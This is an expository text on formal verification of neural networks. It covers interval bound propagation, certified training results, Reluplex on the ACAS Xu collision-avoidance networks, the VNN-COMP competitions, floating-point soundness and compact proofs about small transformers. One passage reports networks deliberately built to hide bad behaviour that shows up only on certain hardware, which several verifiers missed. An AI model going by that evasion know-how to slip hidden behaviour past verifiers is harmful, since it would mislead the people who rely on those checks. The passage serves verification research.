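- ReLU: the range [a, b] becomes [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)].

The method is sound, because the true value always lies in the calculated range, but the range can be too wide. For example, one network can compute ReLU(x), and another can compute the same function as 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). If x is between 0 and 1, the method gives the correct range, [0, 1], for the first network, but gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2] for the second. The output could only be −1 if ReLU(x) were 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, but the method doesn't account for the two being the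 same number.

Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1. Both networks meet it, but interval bound propagation can prove this only for the one that computes ReLU(x). So whether the method succeeds depends on the network, not just the function it computes. The method also can't prove that the small network from earlier, which sorts two numbers x and y, puts them in the right order. That network outputs y − c and x + c, where c = ReLU(y − x). If x and y are between 0 and 1, interval bound propagation gives [−1, 1] for the smaller output and [0, 2] for the larger. The calculated range for the larger minus the smaller is then [−1, 3], which includes negative values.

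We can narrow the ranges by cutting the inputs into pieces. If we divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into 100 equal pieces and apply the method to each, the ranges for 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) together cover only −0.01 to 1.01. But even halving the range of each of a picture's 3,072 inputs produces 2^3072 boxes. Solvers that verify a finished network are more selective about what they split.

### Certified universal approximation

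The classical theorem guarantees an accurate network, but interval bound propagation might give uselessly wide ranges for it. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that some accurate network avoids this problem. Let f be a continuous function on a compact domain, and choose an error δ > 0. There is a ReLU network such that, for every box of inputs in the domain, interval bound propagation gives a range whose ends are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on the box. If the box is a single point, this reduces to the classical theorem.

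In outline, the construction works as follows:

1. Divide the values of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. The value f(x) is then the minimum of f plus the amount of each slice that lies below f(x).
2. Lay a grid over the domain, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 from one grid point to the next.
3. For each slice, find the boxes on the grid where f stays above the slice. For each of these boxes, build a "bump", a small network that outputs 1 on the box and falls to 0 before the neighbouring grid points.
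4. Add up each slice's bumps and cut the total off at 1. Multiply by δ/2, add the results for all the slices, and add the minimum of f.

If f is well above a particular slice on an input box, one of the slice's bumps covers the whole box, so the calculated range for that bump is exactly [1, 1]. The other bumps can only increase the total, which the network cuts off at 1, so the range for the slice is also [1, 1]. This works only because there are bumps for large boxes as well as small ones. With just one bump per grid cell, an input box that spanned several cells could give every bump the range [0, 1], and the calculation wouldn't show that at every point in the box some bump equals 1.

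If f is well below the slice on the input box, every bump gives [0, 0]. If f passes through the whole slice, the true range is the full height of the slice, so the method loses no precision by reporting it. The method loses precision only in slices near the minimum and maximum of f on the box. There are at most two of these at each end, and each adds an error of at most δ/2.

Baader and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 3x − x³ between −2 and 2, divided into five slices, so that the allowed error δ is 1.6. For inputs from −1 to 1, the true values run from −2 to 2, and interval bound propagation on the network gives −2 to 1.2. The upper end is too low by 0.8, which is half of δ. The range is still sound for the network, whose outputs differ slightly from f's.

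The theorem also applies to the functions that trained networks compute, since these are continuous. Suppose a trained network is accurate and robust, but too complicated for interval bound propagation to certify. Then another network exists that is practically as accurate and that the method can certify. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find such a network, either the network we were training was too small or the optimiser failed.

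The proof is constructive, but Baader and colleagues say that it doesn't provide a training method. One problem is the number of boxes, which is 3^3072, or about 10^1466, for a CIFAR-10 picture even if the grid only divides each side of the domain in two. Another is that step 3 requires knowing where f stays above each slice. If f is a trained network, finding this out means verifying f on every box, which is what we wanted the new network to make easy.

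### Why the certifiable network is hard to find

In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem from ReLU to almost any function that networks use in its place. They require only that we can combine copies of the function into one that never decreases and levels off at both ends. ReLU keeps rising, but ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. If we multiply x by a large number first, the rise becomes almost a vertical step, and subtracting a shifted copy of the step gives a bump.

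They also proved that no efficient procedure can construct these networks in general, on the usual assumption that P is not equal to NP. The proof turns a logical formula into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Let step(z) be 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then:

- "not X" is 1 − X.
- "X and Y" is step(X + Y − 1.5).
- "X or Y" is step(X + Y − 0.5).

Networks can't compute an exact step with ReLU, but Wang and colleagues show that an approximate one is good enough. If some choice of inputs makes the formula true, the network's maximum output is close to 1, and otherwise it is close to 0. So anybody who could estimate the network's range to within an error below one half could tell whether the formula can be true. (With an error of one half or more, the estimate is trivial, because 0.5 is always an acceptable answer.)

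Suppose an efficient procedure could turn any network into one on which interval bound propagation is nearly exact. We could apply it to the network for a formula and run interval bound propagation once on the result. We would then know whether the formula can be true. This is the problem we met with universal search, and nobody knows a fast method for it. Wang and colleagues conclude that it's hard to construct a provably robust network even if we already have a robust one.

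This result concerns the worst case, which includes networks that encode difficult logical puzzles. Image classifiers may be easier. The theorem also requires good ranges on every possible box, while a robust classifier needs them only on small boxes around realistic pictures.

### Networks that no training algorithm can compute

Wang and colleagues' theorem allows for a slow procedure that eventually succeeds. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved that for some basic problems in scientific computing, accurate and stable networks exist but no training algorithm can compute them, however long it runs and even if it makes random choices. Stable means that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. An earlier version of the paper, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, states that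 in some cases no randomised training algorithm can compute a network correct to a given number of digits.

For any single training problem, there is an algorithm that ignores the data and prints the weights of a good network, much like the one-line answer to the Goldbach question. So the theorem has to be about algorithms that work for a whole family of problems.

Results of this kind usually assume that an algorithm receives real numbers as approximations. It can read as many digits as it needs, but it must produce its answer after finitely many. A simple example shows how this can make a network impossible to compute. Suppose that a training algorithm receives a number a and must produce a network that always outputs 1 if a is positive and always outputs 0 if a is negative. If a is exactly 0, either network is acceptable. A suitable network exists for every a, and it is very simple because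 its output is constant.

If a is 0, the algorithm must at some point return a network based only on approximations that place a within, say, a billionth of 0. A tiny positive a or a tiny negative a could have produced the same approximations, and so the same network. If the network's output is below one half, it would be wrong by more than one half for the positive a, and if it is one half or more, it would be wrong by at least one half for the negative a. So no algorithm gets within 0.4 of a correct output for every a.

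This example is extremely sensitive to errors in a. Colbrook and colleagues' result is more surprising because their problems are well-conditioned, meaning that the answers are not unduly sensitive to errors in the data. They also describe conditions under which an algorithm can compute accurate and stable networks, and they design such an algorithm.

A related paper, *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), considers training procedures that fix a network's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers, in advance. It finds that for many simple classification problems, any such procedure for ReLU networks will produce a network that is either inaccurate or unstable. Accurate and stable networks exist for these problems, but they presumably have other architectures, since otherwise a procedure could output one of them.

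### What certified training achieves

We can't learn from these theorems how well training does on a particular task such as CIFAR-10, so we have to look at experiments. Training reduces a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the examples. To make a network robust, we want to reduce the loss for the worst picture in the box around each example, but finding that picture is as hard as verifying the network. Adversarial training uses the worst picture that a search can find, so it may underestimate the worst-case loss. Certified training uses guaranteed ranges, usually from interval bound propagation, and may overestimate it.

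The best recent methods combine the two. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which first trains a "teacher" network adversarially. It then trains a "student" of the same architecture both to give the same answers for an altered picture as the teacher gives for the original, and to keep its calculated ranges narrow enough to prove its labels right. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), instead trains the student to imitate the values inside the teacher just before its last layer.

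The table shows CIFAR-10 results from Melis and colleagues. Ordinary accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test pictures that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the percentage that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no alteration within the box changes the label. The verifier is usually more precise than interval bound propagation. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

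| Training method | Ordinary, radius 2/255 | Certified, radius 2/255 | Ordinary, radius 8/255 | Certified, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only (AD-CERT's teacher) | 88.67 | about 0 | 73.55 | about 0 |
| Interval bound propagation only | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

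By comparison, Baader and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best networks trained without regard to robustness were already more than 95% accurate.

The zeros for the teachers mean that the verifier couldn't prove them robust in the time allowed. Melis and colleagues tried ten pictures per teacher, with 1,000 seconds for each picture, and verified none. De Palma tried 500 pictures with similar teachers and certified 1.2% of them at the smaller radius and none at the larger. The teachers may well be robust on many of these pictures. At the larger radius, AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, failed to fool Melis and colleagues' teacher on 42% of the test pictures.

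Even a certified accuracy of 65% is a collection of separate proofs, each about one test picture, so a new picture needs a new proof. That proof can show that the network gives the same label to everything in the box, but not that the label is right, because nobody has written a specification of what the picture shows.

Progress has been slow at the larger radius. In 2019 the best certified accuracy that Baader and colleagues could cite was 32.04%, for a network trained by interval bound propagation alone, with an ordinary accuracy of 49.49%. With better tuning, the same method now reaches 35.28%, about half a percentage point below AD-CERT. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched systematically for the best settings of several methods and found that progress at this radius had stalled and that earlier researchers had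 tuned the older methods poorly. At the smaller radius, better settings raised the ordinary accuracy of the older method CROWN-IBP by nearly six percentage points over the best published results.

The published figures are probably also too high. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers commonly choose a method's settings based on its results on the test pictures. When Kaulen's team chose the settings using separate pictures, every method did worse on the test.

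### Explanations for the shortfall

The proofs account for little of the shortfall at the larger radius. AutoAttack failed to fool the AD-CERT student on 36.69% of the test pictures, and the verifier certified 35.84%, so even a perfect verifier could have added less than one percentage point. Certified training finds a network that is easy to verify but classifies less accurately, and the student's ordinary accuracy is almost 20 points below its teacher's.

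One explanation is that the ranges from interval bound propagation tend to widen with every layer. Training pushes the weights towards values that keep the ranges narrow, which leaves less freedom to fit the pictures. Researchers have found that using more precise ways of calculating the ranges during training generally gives worse results, although this explanation suggests they should help. Both De Palma, and Melis and colleagues, cite the same reason: the more precise ranges make the loss less smooth, and sometimes make it jump after a small adjustment to the weights, which makes training difficult. De Palma also cites research indicating that networks trained with more precise ranges can represent more, so a better optimiser might make those ranges worthwhile.

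De Palma's experiments support the idea that the optimiser is part of the problem. At the smaller radius, adding a teacher to an existing method raised average ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. The architecture was the same with and without the teacher, so the better weights existed in both cases, but the original training procedure did not find them.

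At the larger radius, the teacher raised certified accuracy only from 34.89% to 35.05%, well within the variation between runs. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius, because SortNet does better. SortNet's design guarantees that if no input changes by more than some amount, no output changes by more than that amount either. If the highest output leads the others by more than twice that amount, the label can't change, and proving this doesn't require interval bound propagation.

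But SortNet also computes a continuous function. Baader and colleagues' theorem implies that some ReLU network approximates that function as closely as we like, and that interval bound propagation gives nearly exact ranges for that network. So if ReLU networks do have a limitation here, either the network would have to be much larger than the seven-layer ones in these experiments, or training can't find it.

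## Verifying one trained network: the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu

Certified training is meant to produce networks that are easy to verify. But a designer may already have a trained network and want to know whether it is safe. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

### From a table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns their pilots of possible collisions. ACAS X is a newer design for such a system, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance, weighing the risk of a collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored it in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes the table as too large for current aircraft electronics and presents neural networks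 trained to approximate it.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined an early version with 45 networks. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and the 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
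- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The system chooses which network to use from two more quantities, the previous advice, which has five possibilities, and the time until the two aircraft are too close in height to be safe, which has nine possible values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network outputs five scores, for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

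Each network has six layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and about 13,000 weights. Such a network is tiny by current standards, but nobody could understand it by reading the weights.

Even if we had checked every entry in the table and found them all correct, the networks could still give bad advice, because they only approximate the table. If the table gives two pieces of advice the scores 10 and 11, a network accurate to within 1 might output 11 and 10, which reverses their ranking. The networks also accept every combination of distances, angles and speeds between the table's entries, so there are far more cases to check.

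*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that the networks did as well as the table in simulations. The researchers also found regions where the networks matched the table poorly, and they changed the training to correct this. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that even that many can't rule out a fault between the encounters tested.

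### A safety property as inequalities

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tried to prove is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network doesn't output "clear of conflict". They define the situation by these inequalities:

```
1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800                     (feet)
−0.06 ≤ direction of intruder ≤ 0.06       (radians from straight ahead)
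3.10 ≤ intruder's relative heading ≤ π     (radians; π is head-on)
own speed ≥ 980                            (feet per second)
intruder's speed ≥ 960                     (feet per second)
```

The specification is that for all such inputs, at least one of the other four scores is lower than the score for "clear of conflict". To prove it, a verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies the inequalities above and also these:

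```
score(clear of conflict) ≤ score(weak left)
score(clear of conflict) ≤ score(weak right)
score(clear of conflict) ≤ score(strong left)
score(clear of conflict) ≤ score(strong right)
```

If no input satisfies the whole list, the network has the property.

The property is quite weak. The two aircraft are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second, and in that time even a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees. The property is that the network advises a turn in this situation, whether or not the turn would prevent a collision. Proving that the turn would prevent one would require a world model that covers how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that looked for situations in which an ACAS X table provably prevents collisions.

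### How Reluplex searches

All the inequalities are linear, and so is everything in the network except the ReLUs. A ReLU with input b and output f is always in one of two cases:

- Active: b ≥ 0 and f = b.
- Inactive: b ≤ 0 and f = 0.

A ReLU is linear in each of its two cases, so once we choose a case for every ReLU, looking for a counterexample means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, usually does this quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex algorithm (from "ReLU" and "simplex") is designed to avoid making most of these choices.

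We can work through a network with two ReLUs by hand. It has one input, x, and its output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose x is between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1. Interval bound propagation gives each ReLU the range [0, 1] and their sum the range [0, 2], which isn't good enough. So we split the first ReLU into its two cases:

1. If it is active, x is between 0 and 1. Then −x is never positive, so the second ReLU outputs 0, and y = x, which is at most 1.
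2. If it is inactive, x is between −1 and 0. Then −x is never negative, so the second ReLU outputs −x, and y = −x, which is at most 1.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds. Two ReLUs have four combinations of cases, but we only had to consider two, because choosing a case for the first ReLU narrowed the range of x enough to settle the second. The same thing happens on a larger scale in the ACAS Xu networks, where Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs narrowed the ranges enough to settle the rest.

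Sometimes Reluplex doesn't have to split at all. Katz and colleagues use the same equations to look for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. Call the two ReLUs' inputs b₁ and b₂ and their outputs f₁ and f₂, so that b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. The search starts with every value at 0 and repairs one violation after another:

1. y is too small, so raise it to 0.5.
2. y no longer equals f₁ + f₂, so raise f₁ to 0.5.
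3. f₁ no longer equals ReLU(b₁), because b₁ is still 0. Raise b₁ to 0.5.
4. b₁ no longer equals x, so raise x to 0.5.
5. b₂ no longer equals −x, so lower it to −0.5. ReLU(−0.5) is 0, which is already the value of f₂.

Every condition now holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. If one case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex goes back and tries the other, and it can sometimes detect that several earlier splits were irrelevant and undo them together.

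Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is sound and complete, provided the arithmetic is exact. They also compared it with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple searches in ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit for each search. The best general-purpose solver completed three searches, while Reluplex completed all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

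Reluplex can still take exponentially long in the worst case, and every other method probably can too. Katz and colleagues show that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a fast way to find one would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which is possible only if P = NP.

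The proof turns logical formulas into networks, much as Wang and colleagues' did for interval bound propagation. It uses formulas made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which have to be true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the following expression is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false:

```
1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))
```

The network adds up these values for all n clauses. Some input of zeros and ones gives a total of n exactly when the formula can be true. Checking whether the total always stays below n therefore settles whether the formula can be true, a problem known to be NP-complete.

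We still have to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The expression ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0 at x = 1, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only the inputs 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues' theorem is correct, but their printed proof uses a different expression for this step, which doesn't work. They take a small number ε and require ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be between 0 and ε. This also allows x = 0.5, where the expression is 0, and setting every input to 0.5 makes every clause true for any formula.

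### Which properties held

| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. For the same intruder, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. For an intruder ahead and approaching, the advice isn't "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 8 |
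| 4. For a slower intruder ahead and moving away, the advice isn't "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 3 |
| 5. For a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5 |
| 6. For an intruder far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 network | 50 |
| 7. With a large difference in height, the advice is never a strong turn | no answer for 1 network | – |
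| 8. With a large difference in height after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | false for 1 network | 11 |
| 9. For a nearby intruder after "weak right", the advice is "strong left" | proved for 1 network | 28 |
| 10. For a distant intruder in another network, the advice is "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 network | 6 |

Katz and colleagues proved 130 of the 171 statements they tried, found counterexamples to 36, and got no answer for 5. This took about ten days of computing, not counting the searches that ran out of time.

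The failures of property 2 turned out to be a problem with the specification. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable. The failure of property 8 was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the plan was to retrain the network. But retraining changes the weights, so proofs about the old network don't apply to the new one, and somebody has to run the verifier again.

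Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to the inputs could change one network's advice. They chose five situations and tested boxes of inputs of five sizes around each. For one situation, the proof took 6 seconds for the smallest box and about four hours for a box ten times as wide. They proved a similar property for all inputs at once, but only on small networks. Such a proof has to compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs.

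### Branch and bound

Most of the leading verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines quick calculations of guaranteed ranges with splitting:

1. Calculate guaranteed bounds on the output for all the inputs in question.
2. If the bounds prove the property, stop. If a quick search finds a counterexample, stop as well.
3. Otherwise, divide the problem in two, either by cutting the range of an input or by splitting a ReLU into its two cases. Repeat for each half.

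Reluplex also splits ReLUs, but it relies on the simplex method at every stage. The calculations in branch and bound take less computing time, and a graphics processor can do them for many parts of the problem at once.

The bounds are also tighter than those from interval bound propagation. Suppose a ReLU's input z is between a negative number l and a positive number u. The ReLU's output is then on or below the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, and on or above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. A verifier can replace the ReLU with these two lines and keep the bounds as formulas in the network's inputs, so that terms can cancel.

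This is enough to verify the small network from earlier that sorts two numbers x and y, which interval bound propagation couldn't do. If d = y − x, the output that should be larger minus the other output is 2·ReLU(d) − d, and we need to prove that this is never negative. Replacing ReLU(d) with the lower line αd shows that the difference is at least (2α − 1)d. If x and y are between 0 and 1, d can be anything from −1 to 1, so α = 0 and α = 1 both give a useless lower bound of −1. But α = ½ gives a lower bound of 0, which proves the property without splitting.

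Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN adjust these slopes automatically, much as training adjusts weights. In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, so the verifier also has to split.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 30 sets.

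The ACAS Xu tasks are now easy. Three tools solved all 186 of the competition's tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Checking properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks accounts for 180 of the tasks. The 186 include the five statements on which Reluplex had run out of time.

Many of the other tasks ask whether an image classifier gives the same answer for every picture in a small box. But the competition covers other kinds of property too:

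- A network that predicts how much longer an aircraft part will last should behave consistently, for example by giving the same or a lower answer when the wear increases.
- A network that proposes settings for an electrical grid should not break the grid's physical limits by more than an allowed amount.
- A network that generates pictures of a vehicle ahead should show it at the requested distance.
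- A network that controls a simulated drone should keep it stable.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of about 3,370 tasks (roughly 94%) in the main part of the competition. This makes verification look easier than it is, since nearly a third of the tasks involve networks with only about 4,000 parameters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits anything, solved almost half. Konstantin Kaulen selected 60 tasks of varying difficulty about networks from certified training, and α,β-CROWN solved 63% of them.

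One set of tasks comes from ReluSplitter, a program that turns a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify.

The competition's largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the specifications for it let only a single pixel change. Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about 75 million times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Language models also use a design called the transformer, which contains more complicated operations than ReLU. The competition has a set of tasks about transformers, but the two networks in that set have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

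Even if verifiers could handle a language model, we would need a specification. The competition's text tasks show why writing one is difficult. In one, a network must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns the user's sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network classifies the list. To define the inputs, researchers reworded a sentence in various ways and drew a box around the resulting lists. A verifier can prove that the small network gives the right answer for every list in the box. But a user might choose a wording whose numbers fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

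### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave incorrect results or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, nnenum 58 times, NeuralSAT 94 times and Agate, a new tool, 955 times. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition doesn't require tools to supply a proof when they report that a property holds. If a tool wrongly reports this, the organisers usually find out only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some tools don't try to supply proofs. SobolBox reports that a property holds if it has searched for violations and found none, and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

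To catch such mistakes, researchers have added tasks with known answers. For one set, they choose logical formulas that they already know can or can't be true and turn them into networks, as in the proof that the problem is NP-complete. Another set has hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to make tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

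Such a requirement would matter more if AI systems wrote the verifiers. Two researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write Vibecheck, which came second, over two months. It has no recorded errors, but nobody has proved it correct. If it supplied proofs, its users wouldn't need to trust its code.

### Exact networks and running networks

The ACAS Xu results also depend on an assumption about arithmetic. Computers usually run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits. Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is sound in exact arithmetic, but they ran it in floating point because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They checked regularly that the rounding errors were small, but acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee soundness. So even their results about the networks as computed in exact arithmetic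 could in principle be wrong.

A correct proof about the exact network also might not apply to the one on the aircraft. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but still round. They often split a long sum between processors, and the order of the additions can vary with the hardware and software, and even from one run to the next.

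A verifier can therefore be wrong because of its own rounding, or because the running network rounds differently from the network in the proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that verifiers fail when they neglect floating-point error. They found inputs to an ordinary trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness, and they designed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. They conclude that a verifier has to model the rounding in both itself and the network, either accurately or with a margin certain to cover it.

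Many verifiers allow for their own rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that this makes them sound only for the network as computed in exact arithmetic. They proved that the usual ways of calculating ranges, including interval bound propagation, can give a range that contains the exact output but misses other outputs the network could produce when it runs.

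They then tested eight well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently on different computers. The networks, which recognise handwritten digits, got 98% of the test pictures right on some computers and almost none on others. Each verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. In one of these networks, the bad behaviour didn't appear in any of the eight combinations of hardware and software the researchers tried, although adding the numbers in a different order would produce it.

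This doesn't show that an ordinary network is likely to fail in the same way, since these networks were built to fail. It matters most when whoever supplies the network has a reason to deceive whoever verifies it. For an honestly trained network, the main danger is that rounding could change which score is lowest when the lowest scores are close.

One remedy is to always run the network on the same hardware and software, with the additions in a fixed order, so that a verifier can follow that order and the same rounding rules. Szász and colleagues say that interval bound propagation is then sound for the running network. Such a fixed setup seems more realistic for a device on an aircraft than for a large model spread over many processors. Another remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of decimal or binary places, so the rounding errors have a known limit.

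If the order of addition can vary, a verifier could add a safety margin to every sum. When n numbers are added in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, a standard bound on the rounding error is about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the total of their absolute values. For the sums of about 50 terms in an ACAS Xu network, that is roughly three millionths of that total. The verifier would have to carry these margins from layer to layer, and would fail to certify some safe networks.

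Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier will need strong assumptions about the computer to be sound for networks as they actually run, because covering every possibility exactly would take too much computation. The safety margin avoids some of that computation by giving up exactness, but it also requires assuming that the software does the same calculation and changes only the order of the additions.

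## Proofs about small transformers, and programs extracted from networks

Reluplex and its successors work from a network's weights and don't use any explanation of how the network computes its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such an explanation by reasoning backwards from the weights to an algorithm that a person can follow. We could use that algorithm to shorten a proof about the network, or we could write it out as an ordinary program, prove the program correct and run it instead of the network.

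### Finding the largest number in a list

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten the proof. They used small transformers that output the largest of K whole numbers, each from 0 to 63. They trained 151 networks for K = 4, which differed only in their random seeds, and 604 more for K = 5, 10 or 20. The K = 4 networks were trained on fewer than 2.5% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, but on average they gave the right answer for 99.92% of all of them.

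The networks have a single layer and no ReLUs. They use attention, the operation that distinguishes transformers from the networks discussed so far. Each network gives every entry in the list a weight and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then uses the weights to average the entries' contributions to the scores of the 64 possible answers, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

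Gross and colleagues found that all 151 networks work in much the same way. Raising an entry by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. Each entry mostly raises its own score, by about 22 points more than it raises the average other score. In the list 50, 12, 49, 30, the 50 gets about 77% of the weight, the 49 gets about 23%, and the rest get almost none, so 50 scores about 12 points higher than 49. The list 49, 49, 49, 50 is harder because the three 49s together get 47% of the weight. This shrinks the lead to about 1.5 points, which smaller influences in the network could reverse.

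### Three lengths of proof

The theorem to prove is that a given network is right on at least some fraction of all possible lists. Each proof has two parts: a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design, and a record of that calculation on one network's weights. The result applies to one network but covers every input, whereas the certificates for image classifiers each covered a small box around one picture.

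The simplest method is to run the network on every list. This gives the network's exact accuracy, but each extra entry multiplies the number of lists by 64.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the network to be right about 50, 12, 49, 30, the score for 50 has to beat every other score, such as the score for 49. Multiply its lead by the total of the weights before scaling. The result is a sum of four terms, one per entry, and each term depends only on that entry and on the last number in the list. (The order of the other entries has a small effect, which the full proof handles by assuming the worst order.) The sum for 50, 12, 49, 30 is therefore exactly halfway between the sums for these two lists:

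- 50, 12, 12, 30
- 50, 49, 49, 30

If the network gives the right answer for both, the two sums are positive, so the sum for the original list is positive too. The same is true for every other rival score. So we only have to check lists with at most three different numbers, and the number of cases scales with 64³ instead of 64ᴷ.

The shortest proofs avoid even that. They use the rest of the explanation, for example that an entry's weight depends almost entirely on its size, and assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues devised 100 versions of these proofs, for 102 strategies in all. The table gives averages over the networks.

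| Proof | Operations, K = 4 | Guaranteed accuracy, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | Guaranteed accuracy, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2¹⁴⁸ (infeasible) | – |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
| The same, without separating shared parts | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2²⁴ | 48.6% |

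For K = 20 there are about 10³⁶ possible lists, but the middle-sized proof still took less than two minutes. Sampling suggests the true accuracy is about 99.5%.

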